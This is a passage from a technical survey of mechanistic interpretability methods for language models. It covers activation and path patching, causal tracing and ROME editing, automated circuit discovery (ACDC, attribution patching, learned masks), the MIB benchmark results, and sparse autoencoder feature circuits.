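Researchers can also use noise to corrupt the prompt itself, by adding random numbers to the embeddings of key tokens. This avoids having to write a second prompt, but Zhang and Nanda found signs that it disrupts the model's normal operation. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average of 58% of their attention. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise left attention split between the two names, at 26% and 21%. After noise, restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 after a name swap.

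Noise exaggerates only on some tasks. It produced sharper peaks than token replacement in a test of factual recall, but weaker ones in addition and subtraction. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens, and using noise only when no comparable tokens are available.

### Choosing the direction

The steps above copy clean values into the corrupted run, which is called denoising. The reverse, noising, copies corrupted values into the clean run. Denoising tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

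Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If the output requires both A and B, like the drug and the proteins it activates, denoising either one alone does nothing, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising either one alone does nothing. The first gate is a counterexample to the claim in *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

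Denoising can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head alone does not. The neuron's clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

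Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, so their results may not carry over to noising. Both directions use the same pair of prompts, so a researcher who has set up one experiment can easily run the other.

### Choosing the metric

In the invented example, head B's logit-difference score is twice head A's, but patching head B mainly shifts probability from both names to other words, which now have 79% of it. "Mary" has become less likely relative to most of those words. The logit difference still improves because the corrupted run strongly favoured "John", and any damage that removes this preference raises the score. The other two metrics rank head A higher. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about such false positives and suggest checking the two answers' logits separately.

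They still trust logit difference most. It is unaffected by units that raise both names' logits equally, and it changes roughly in proportion to what each unit adds to the residual stream. Probability doesn't change proportionally, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy and rank are worse for exploration because they change only when an effect crosses a threshold.

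Measuring probability can also miss units that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two heads, called "negative name movers", that lower the correct name's logit. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads scored −0.022, which missed the cutoff of about −0.027, though measuring logit difference did detect it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both heads.

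KL divergence compares the whole output with the clean run's output, so it registers any difference, including changes in the probabilities of words the researcher did not think to check, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Calculating several metrics takes almost no extra compute, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise doing so and investigating any disagreement between them.

### Choosing how much to patch

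Patching a head at every position at once shows whether it matters anywhere in the prompt. Patching one position at a time also shows where it matters, but this takes more runs, and averaging the results by position makes sense only if the prompts share a template. Zhang and Nanda patched individual positions in a small model that completes Python documentation by repeating an argument's name, and found most of the effects at the name's earlier occurrence and at the last token. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to heads, neurons and individual paths.

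If restoring single layers has little effect, a researcher can restore several adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers jointly with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak summed effect, respectively. A peak in a window plot therefore describes the whole window rather than the layer at its centre.

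Patching one unit at a time also leaves some interactions almost untested. Suppose head A feeds head B, with outputs summarised by the numbers $a$ and $b$. Let $a_0$ be A's clean value, and let B normally respond with $b = ma + c$. Patching A moves the pair along that line, and patching B keeps $a = a_0$. The expression

$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero in both cases. A researcher could add any multiple of it to a proposed mechanism and still predict every single-unit result correctly, yet get the output wrong when both heads change independently.

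Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) make this argument in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* and test how much it matters in practice. In real models the response is not exactly linear, so single-unit patching can partly detect the interaction. But in 171 of 185 runs on three models, the mean-square signal from the interaction was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites at once.

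Kadu and colleagues also tested for one important interaction in the name-completion circuit. They measured a name mover head's effect with an upstream S-inhibition head unchanged and again with it altered. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so the single-head measurement could be reused for this pair. They treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

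### Causal tracing and the storage of facts

The most influential patching experiment is probably the one in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which investigated where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, stores facts. Meng and colleagues gave the model 1,000 prompts that it could complete correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and corrupted the subject ("The Space Needle") by adding noise to its embeddings. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, because weaker noise did too little damage for them to measure recovery. They then restored clean activations one location at a time, a procedure they called causal tracing.

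The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the total effect. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which was unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had a negligible effect, so separating their contributions required restoring ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the best window of MLP layers raised the correct answer's probability by 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. A further experiment restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring early layers then lost its effect, while restoring later layers largely kept it, so the restored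 information seems to have acted through the MLP layers in between.

From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that middle-layer MLPs read a representation of the subject and add recalled properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They also inferred that the facts are stored in the weights of those MLPs, which requires a further step because tracing changes only activations, not weights.

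They tested it with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value when given a key. Let $k$ be the MLP's internal activation for the subject and $v$ an output that makes the model state a new fact. ROME changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top,$$

where $C$ summarises the keys found in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is chosen so that $\hat W k = v$. The change has rank one and disturbs other stored keys as little as possible.

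After edits that inserted false facts such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects, the correct answer still had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took this to confirm the tracing results.

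The sharp peak in the tracing results depends partly on the corruption method and the metric. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment with 145 pairs of real prompts and found that noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping the subject did. The peak near layer 16 was hardly noticeable when they swapped subjects. The subject's last token had 4.33 times as much effect as its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models, up to 20 billion parameters, and with several kinds of noise. The evidence that MLPs at the subject play some role is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a narrow band of layers at one token.

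### Whether location predicts where editing works

If tracing reveals where a fact is stored, editing a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. They traced each fact separately, edited it with ROME at each of several layers, and measured how much the edit raised the probability of a new, false answer.

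At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored well outside the layers that editing methods usually target, but edits to the usual layers still worked on them.

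This test is weak partly because ROME nearly always succeeded. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, such as generalization to paraphrases, with other editing methods, and with other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noised subject, a task almost the same as the tracing experiment.

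The study refutes the idea that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit, but Hase and colleagues note that it does not refute the claim that middle-layer MLPs help GPT-J recall facts in normal operation. A change in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so the best layer to edit need not be the one that normally recalls the fact. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at a particular layer shows that the layer can hold the fact, but gives little evidence about whether it held the fact before the edit.

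*Weight Patching* (2026), a later paper on locating behaviour in weights, describes activation patching as a way to find where signals take effect while the model runs, including places that only route or combine them.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located. They used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B that seemed to encode truthfulness. Steering these heads with a standard method made the model's answers more truthful, while steering random heads usually did not. This difference was due to a weak editing method. When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched training across the whole model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked just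 as well on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The heads were located by probing, so the experiment did not directly test causal tracing, but it does undermine the use of edits to confirm a location.

Where an edit is made may still affect how well it lasts and how far its effects spread. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that methods guided by causal tracing tend to disturb similar but unrelated facts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which parts of a model to retrain. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and retrained the same number of parameters under each localization method. Some edits targeted parts identified by causal tracing or a gradient-based estimate of it. Others targeted MLP layers that appeared to look up facts about the subject before later parts turned them into an answer.

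Guo and colleagues found that edits to the lookup layers held up better when they rephrased questions as multiple choice, and that the models were slower to relearn the old facts from related examples. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than retraining the whole model. They suggest that tracing tends to pick out the parts that extract the answer, so an edit there can leave the fact available by another route. For facts about athletes, they used probes to find the lookup layers, choosing those where the athlete's sport rapidly became easier to read. For more varied facts, they used path patching to measure how much each MLP affected the output through the parts that extract the answer.

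## Searching for a whole circuit

To find a whole circuit, researchers have to combine the results of many patching experiments. They first did this by hand and later wrote algorithms for it. They usually test these algorithms on the name-completion circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2 Small.

### The indirect object circuit

The task is called indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object in "John gave a drink to Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

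They traced the circuit backwards from the output using path patching, which measures the path-specific effects defined earlier. Each sentence had a counterpart with three unrelated names. To test whether a head $h$ directly affects some later part of the model, the receiver, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both sentences and store the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with $h$'s output from the counterpart, while holding all other heads at their original values. The change can now reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Record the receiver's new input.
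3. Run the original sentence once more with that new input to the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

With the output logits as the receiver, three heads in the late layers, called name movers, caused a large drop. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the representation of a name through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

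Wang and colleagues next chose the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend, as the receivers. Using path patching, they found the four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), which attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads' values in turn depended on four heads active at the second "John". Two attend directly to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to "went", the word after the first "John". They can do this because an earlier head has recorded at "went" that the preceding word was "John". Both pairs mainly convey the position of the first "John". Altering this position signal in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused, while changing the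 name but not its position caused less than 8%.

| Class | Main heads | Active at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 2 | Second "John" | Find the first "John" |
| Induction | 2 | Second "John" | Find the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
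| Name mover | 3 | Final "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

The circuit's other three heads are also duplicate token and induction heads. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when all attention heads outside the circuit were ablated but the MLP layers were still running.

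Finding the circuit took a lot of manual work, and Wang and colleagues still skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model. Some of the heads that directly affected its output attended to neither name, so another model would need its own investigation.

### Why exact search is intractable

The most thorough alternative would be to test every possible circuit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete causal account of $n$ components would take $2^n$ forward passes. The coarse graph of the princess model has only 375 edges, but those edges have about $8 \times 10^{112}$ possible subsets.

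Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of circuit discovery have no fast algorithm, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Many versions are also hard to solve approximately, although some more modest ones are tractable. The large number of candidate circuits does not by itself explain this difficulty, since a road map also contains a huge number of routes and fast algorithms can find the shortest.

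One example of the difficulty is a toy network with five units that answers a prompt correctly if at least one remaining unit is active on that prompt.

| Unit | Active on prompts |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 |
| B | 3, 4 |
| C | 1, 3 |
| D | 2 |
| E | 4 |

The smallest circuit that answers all four prompts is A and B. Finding it is an instance of set cover, a classic problem for which no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. One shortcut is to try removing each unit in turn. In alphabetical order, A can be removed because C and D cover its prompts, and B can be removed because C and E cover its prompts. None of C, D and E can then be removed, so the shortcut ends with three units. In reverse order, it would have found A and B.

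These hardness results concern the worst case, and circuits in trained networks may be easier to find. Still, the results explain why every practical method takes shortcuts and can't guarantee finding the smallest circuit.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It works backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues did, but removes edges instead of adding heads:

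1. Run the corrupted prompts and store all activations. Start with the full graph as the current circuit.
2. Go through the nodes from the output to the input. For each node, consider its incoming edges one by one.
3. Replace the value on that edge with its corrupted value, in addition to all edges already removed, and run the model.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and these predictions, averaged over the prompts. If removing the edge raised it by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.

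The threshold $\tau$ controls the circuit's size. It limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but not the total increase, so if $\tau$ is 0.01 and the algorithm removes 300 edges, the divergence could approach 3.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept only 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. It was less reliable on two tiny transformers built to run known programs. It did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, though on at least one of the two models it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zero. In one case the result also depended on the order in which ACDC tested the edges, as in the toy example.

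ACDC needs a separate forward pass for each edge it tests. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and larger models have many more edges and slower forward passes.

### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching avoids these separate runs by using the gradient. Let $L$ be the metric, and let $a$ be an activation with values $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{corr}}$ on the two prompts. The estimated effect of patching the corrupted value into the clean run is

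$$\Delta L \approx (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

with the gradient taken on the clean run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges, a method known as edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from $u$ to $v$, EAP multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. Because $v$'s input is a sum, all edges into $v$ share the same gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore provide everything needed to score every edge. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

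The estimate is exact if the output changes in proportion to the activation while everything else stays fixed. In the earlier example $y = 2a + 3m + 4am$, the gradients on the clean run are 6 for $a$ and 7 for $m$. Attribution patching therefore predicts that corrupting them one at a time will change the output by −6 and −7, which matches exact patching. But corrupting both changes the output by −9, not by the sum of −13, because each score includes the whole interaction. Even perfect estimates of single effects therefore don't determine the combined effect of a set of units. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) makes the same point about circuits.

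The estimates can be inaccurate in real networks. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that estimated effects matched exact effects only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large overall. EAP nevertheless agreed with hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that selection depends more on the order of the scores than on their exact size. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with hand-found circuits is an imperfect test, since those circuits contain errors. They suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

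### When the gradient is flat

Suppose a unit $m$ affects the output through $y = \min(m, 1)$, and corrupting the prompt lowers $m$ from 3 to 0. The output is flat around $m = 3$, so the gradient there is 0 and attribution patching predicts no change, but the output actually falls from 1 to 0. The gradient at the corrupted value, $m = 0$, is 1, which also gives a wrong prediction, a change of −3.

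Averaging the gradient along the path from 3 to 0 solves the problem. The gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so the average is 1/3:

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (0 - 3) = -1.$$

This technique is called integrated gradients. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, compute the gradients for each blend and average them. Their default is five blends, which takes five backward passes and at least six forward passes. Using only a few blends can give a rough answer. In the example, five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) give −0.6, and fifty give −0.96.

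Flat regions are common in transformers. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes in its attention scores hardly affect its output. If the metric is the KL divergence from the clean output, it is at its minimum on the clean run, so every gradient is zero and plain EAP can't rank the edges. EAP-IG still works because it takes gradients on the blended prompts, where the divergence is not at its minimum.

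Because EAP-IG changes the whole prompt, it also treats interactions differently. If $a$ and $m$ in the earlier example rise together from 0 to 1, their average gradients are 4 and 5, giving scores of −4 and −5, which sum to the total effect of −9. The method splits the interaction equally between the two units. These scores may be a better guide to what a group of units does, but they no longer estimate the effects of patching each unit alone, which are −6 and −7.

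Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small by checking how well each circuit alone reproduced the model's behaviour. EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat EAP's on every task, and circuits based on exact patching sometimes beat both. Selecting edges with a greedy search produced better circuits than taking the edges with the highest scores.

Other researchers have tried to correct the gradient. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways attribution patching misses important units, proposed a fix for each, and gave a way to bound the probability that misses remain. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses a second-order correction, which accounts for how fast the gradient is changing. In GPT-2 Small's name-completion task, one head in layer 4 had the seventh-largest effect when patched, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction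 moved it up to 12th. The correction does not help with $\min(m,1)$ at $m=3$, because the gradient and its rate of change are both zero there.

### Learning which edges to keep

Another approach is to train the circuit directly. Each edge $e$ from $u$ to $v$ gets a mask value $\alpha_e$ between 0 and 1, and the input to $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \alpha_e z_u + (1-\alpha_e) z'_u,$$

where $z_u$ is $u$'s output in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the masks, but not the model's weights, to keep the predictions close to the original while closing as many edges as possible. At the end, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, subnetwork probing, which masks whole units.

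*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduced the best-known version for edges. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Edge Pruning found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those from ACDC or EAP, with less than half as many edges. It also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times as large. However, masking each edge separately requires storing every earlier node's output instead of just their sum, and the CodeLlama run used 32 high-end GPUs. EAP is faster on small datasets.

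Masks have an advantage over single-edge scores because training evaluates many removals together, so interactions between edges affect the result. Masks can also mislead, as a later section explains. A mask normally yields one circuit of one size. To get another, the researcher has to adjust the penalty on open edges and train again.

Arora and colleagues designed Matryoshka Attribution to avoid this. It learns a score $s_i$ for each unit or edge. Each training step draws a random budget $k$ and sets the masks to $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$. The step then adjusts the scores to improve the behaviour under that budget. Because all budgets share the same scores, one run produces a single ranking that gives a circuit of any size.

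Arora and colleagues also proved that the first gradient step computes the same kind of score as attribution patching, apart from a constant shift. One full step of simple training, averaged over budgets, gives integrated gradients. Further training can correct errors in scores based on the gradient alone.

The methods' costs for GPT-2 Small compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
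|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge separately | About 32,500 | 0 |
| ACDC | Up to about 32,500 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five blends | 6 | 5 |
| Learned mask | 2 per training step | 1 per training step |

The first four rows give the computation needed for each pair of prompts. Training a mask uses new prompts at each step, and the total computation depends on the number of steps, not directly on the number of edges. Arora and colleagues used 5,000 steps in one set of experiments. ACDC tests each edge only once, and the number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes, although Syed and colleagues describe the computation ACDC needs as growing exponentially with the number of nodes.

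### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had been comparing methods using different tasks and measures. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, provides a common test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports the results of a competition that used it.

The circuit part of MIB has four kinds of task:

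- completing a sentence with the right name;
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?";
- answering grade-school science questions, in an easy and a hard set.

The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB includes only the twelve combinations of model and task in which the model reaches at least 75% accuracy.

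Entrants submit either a score for each edge or node, or a series of circuits ranging from 0.1% to 50% of the model. MIB patches everything outside each circuit with corrupted values and computes faithfulness, which is the logit difference rescaled so that the fully corrupted model scores 0 and the intact model scores 1. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

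The two measures can disagree sharply because faithfulness can exceed 1. For instance, a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Suppose one method's faithfulness is 0 over half the range of circuit sizes and 2 over the other half, while another's is always 1. Both have a CPR of 1, but the first has a CMD of 1 and the second has a CMD of 0. A method scores well on CPR by finding parts that promote the right answer, and on CMD by reproducing the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses.

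Arora and colleagues also criticize CPR for weighting circuit sizes on a linear scale, so that circuits containing more than half the model account for half the range. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just because its faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit approaches the full model.

These are some of the 2025 results on the name-completion task:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen |
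|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stability filtering | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. Stability filtering discards edges whose scores switch between positive and negative when the sample of prompts changes. It then selects edges more carefully than by rank alone. Overall in the competition, the ensemble did best on CPR, and stability filtering did especially well on CMD.

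The CPR and CMD figures in a row can't describe the same circuits, because a curve with an average height of 1.85 must have a CMD of at least 0.85. The researchers probably selected edges differently for each measure. Hanna and colleagues note that keeping only the components with the highest positive scores makes a circuit perform better but omits components that matter because they lower performance.

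EAP-IG beat exact patching on Qwen, even though it uses gradients to approximate patching. One possible reason is that patching edges one at a time counts an interaction in full for each edge involved, while EAP-IG divides it between them.

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka Attribution ranked first on the MIB leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A perfect copy of the model would score 1. Training in these experiments maximised the logit difference itself, which encourages circuits to exceed the model's performance.

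Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (*Slaying the Hydra*, 2026) found that Matryoshka Attribution's higher CPR came mostly from this overshoot. They compared its published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner. On the sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations, which has a maximum of 12, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0. The leaderboard result is still meaningful, because Matryoshka Attribution's faithfulness rose at smaller circuit sizes and researchers could train it with a different objective. But its published circuits are better evidence about which parts promote the right answer than about how the model normally behaves.

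JuntaLearner also learns scores by gradient descent, but it patches the circuit itself instead of everything outside it. Each step samples sets of heads, patches each set with corrupted values, and raises the scores of heads in the sets that do the most damage when patched. The sets start large and shrink during training, so the method can find heads that matter only in combination, such as backup heads, before it separates their contributions.

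Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the damage from removing each method's top-ranked heads on 15 other combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one configuration per model, about the same as exact patching of single heads (0.64), and EAP averaged 0.56. Exact patching and EAP got these scores when heads were ranked from the most positive effect to the most negative. Ranking by absolute size lowered exact patching to 0.56 and EAP to 0.39. EAP-IG scored 0.51 at best, below EAP's 0.56, although it beats EAP on most of MIB's tasks. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the units, the metric and the treatment of signs.

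### Searching larger models

Methods that patch each unit separately take longer as the number of units grows. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues searched over Llama-3.1 8B's attention heads on their slowest task, exact patching took 97 minutes and JuntaLearner took 14 to 16. Exact patching was faster on smaller models, because JuntaLearner's training time does not fall with the number of heads.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) present CircuitLasso in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. The method stores the activations from one forward pass per prompt, without interventions or backward passes. It then uses linear regression to predict each unit's activation from those of earlier units, with a penalty that sets weak connections to zero. On 16 synthetic cases with known circuits and on the name-completion task, it was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG and took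 much less time. They also applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Regression, however, detects only association, so two units that both respond to a third may appear to be connected if the third is not among the units studied. Yin and colleagues therefore present the result as a map of strong dependencies, not a measurement of causal effects. They also acknowledge that their method, unlike masks, does not optimise faithfulness directly. A researcher could use such a map to choose candidates for patching.

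Larger models also seem to have larger circuits. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a circuit of 341 edges for modular arithmetic in GPT-2 Small and one of 8,923 edges in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The GPT-2 circuit preserved 97% of the behaviour, while the Llama circuit preserved 82% and took about eight hours to find.

Faster search still relies on the assumptions in the set-up. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods average scores over all prompts and return one circuit. These methods assume that the model handles every prompt in the same way, so they would not reveal a second mechanism if there were one.

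The algorithms also leave out much of what Wang and colleagues did by hand. They return a list of edges, and someone still has to work out, for example, that one head copies names and another detects repetition. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that this step still largely requires human analysis and introduces a benchmark for AI agents that attempt it.

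## Choosing the units a circuit is made of

The search methods in the previous section all choose from a list of units that the researcher supplies. If the list contains only attention heads, the result will be a set of heads, even if the model represents the relevant information in some other form. Mueller and colleagues organise their survey of causal interpretability around this choice of unit, which they call a mediator.

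Heads and neurons are the obvious candidates, because they are already part of the model and a researcher can test them one by one. But neurons are often polysemantic, heads can mix roles too, and several units can share a single role. Suppose two neurons in the princess model take the values

$$n_1 = g + p, \qquad n_2 = g - p,$$

where $g$ is 1 for a female subject and 0 for a male one, and $p$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. Later layers recover $g$ by averaging the two neurons and $p$ by halving their difference. Both neurons are 1 on "The princess lost" and 0 on "The prince lost". Patching only the first neuron with its prince value gives 0 and 1, which later layers read as $g = 0.5$ and $p = -0.5$. The patch has made half the intended change to gender and has also disturbed number, which was the same in both prompts. Patching both neurons works for this pair, but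 not for prompts that also differ in number. Patching along the direction in which both neurons rise together changes only gender in every case.

There are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to learn the useful ones, usually by fitting parameters that are not part of the model. Mueller and colleagues suggest matching the unit to the goal. Heads or whole layers may be enough to locate a behaviour. To test a hypothesis about how the model works, they suggest searching for subspaces that match the variables in the hypothesis. For open-ended exploration they favour features learned without labels, since researchers can guess wrong about what a model represents. For example, researchers first looked inside a model trained on the board game Othello for a record of black and white pieces, but the model represented pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, so the label for each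 colour swapped every turn.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns directions without labels. It tries to rebuild each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where the $v_i$ are the feature directions, $f_i(x)$ is how active each feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If a researcher discarded this error term, the circuit would describe the reconstruction instead of the model. Keeping it makes the sum exact, so inserting the autoencoder changes nothing until someone intervenes.

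Marks and colleagues treated every feature and every error term as a node, estimated each node's effect from gradients, and kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold. They tested the method on verb agreement, where "The girl that the teacher sees" requires "has" and "The girls that the teacher sees" requires "have". They also built circuits from neurons in the same way.

| Nodes needed to explain about half the behaviour or more | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
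|---|---|---|
| Features and error terms | About 100 | About 500 |
| Neurons | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |

This comparison favors features, because an error node is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested the feature circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the models, while removing those in attention and MLP layers did less harm. The tests covered only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

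The circuits chosen for closer study were small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, but they recovered only about 21% of the behaviour. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause about the teacher, where the model needs the subject's number to predict the verb.

Features also allow narrow edits. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task. This made the classifier generalise better, even though they had no data that separated gender from profession.

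### Transcoders and attribution graphs

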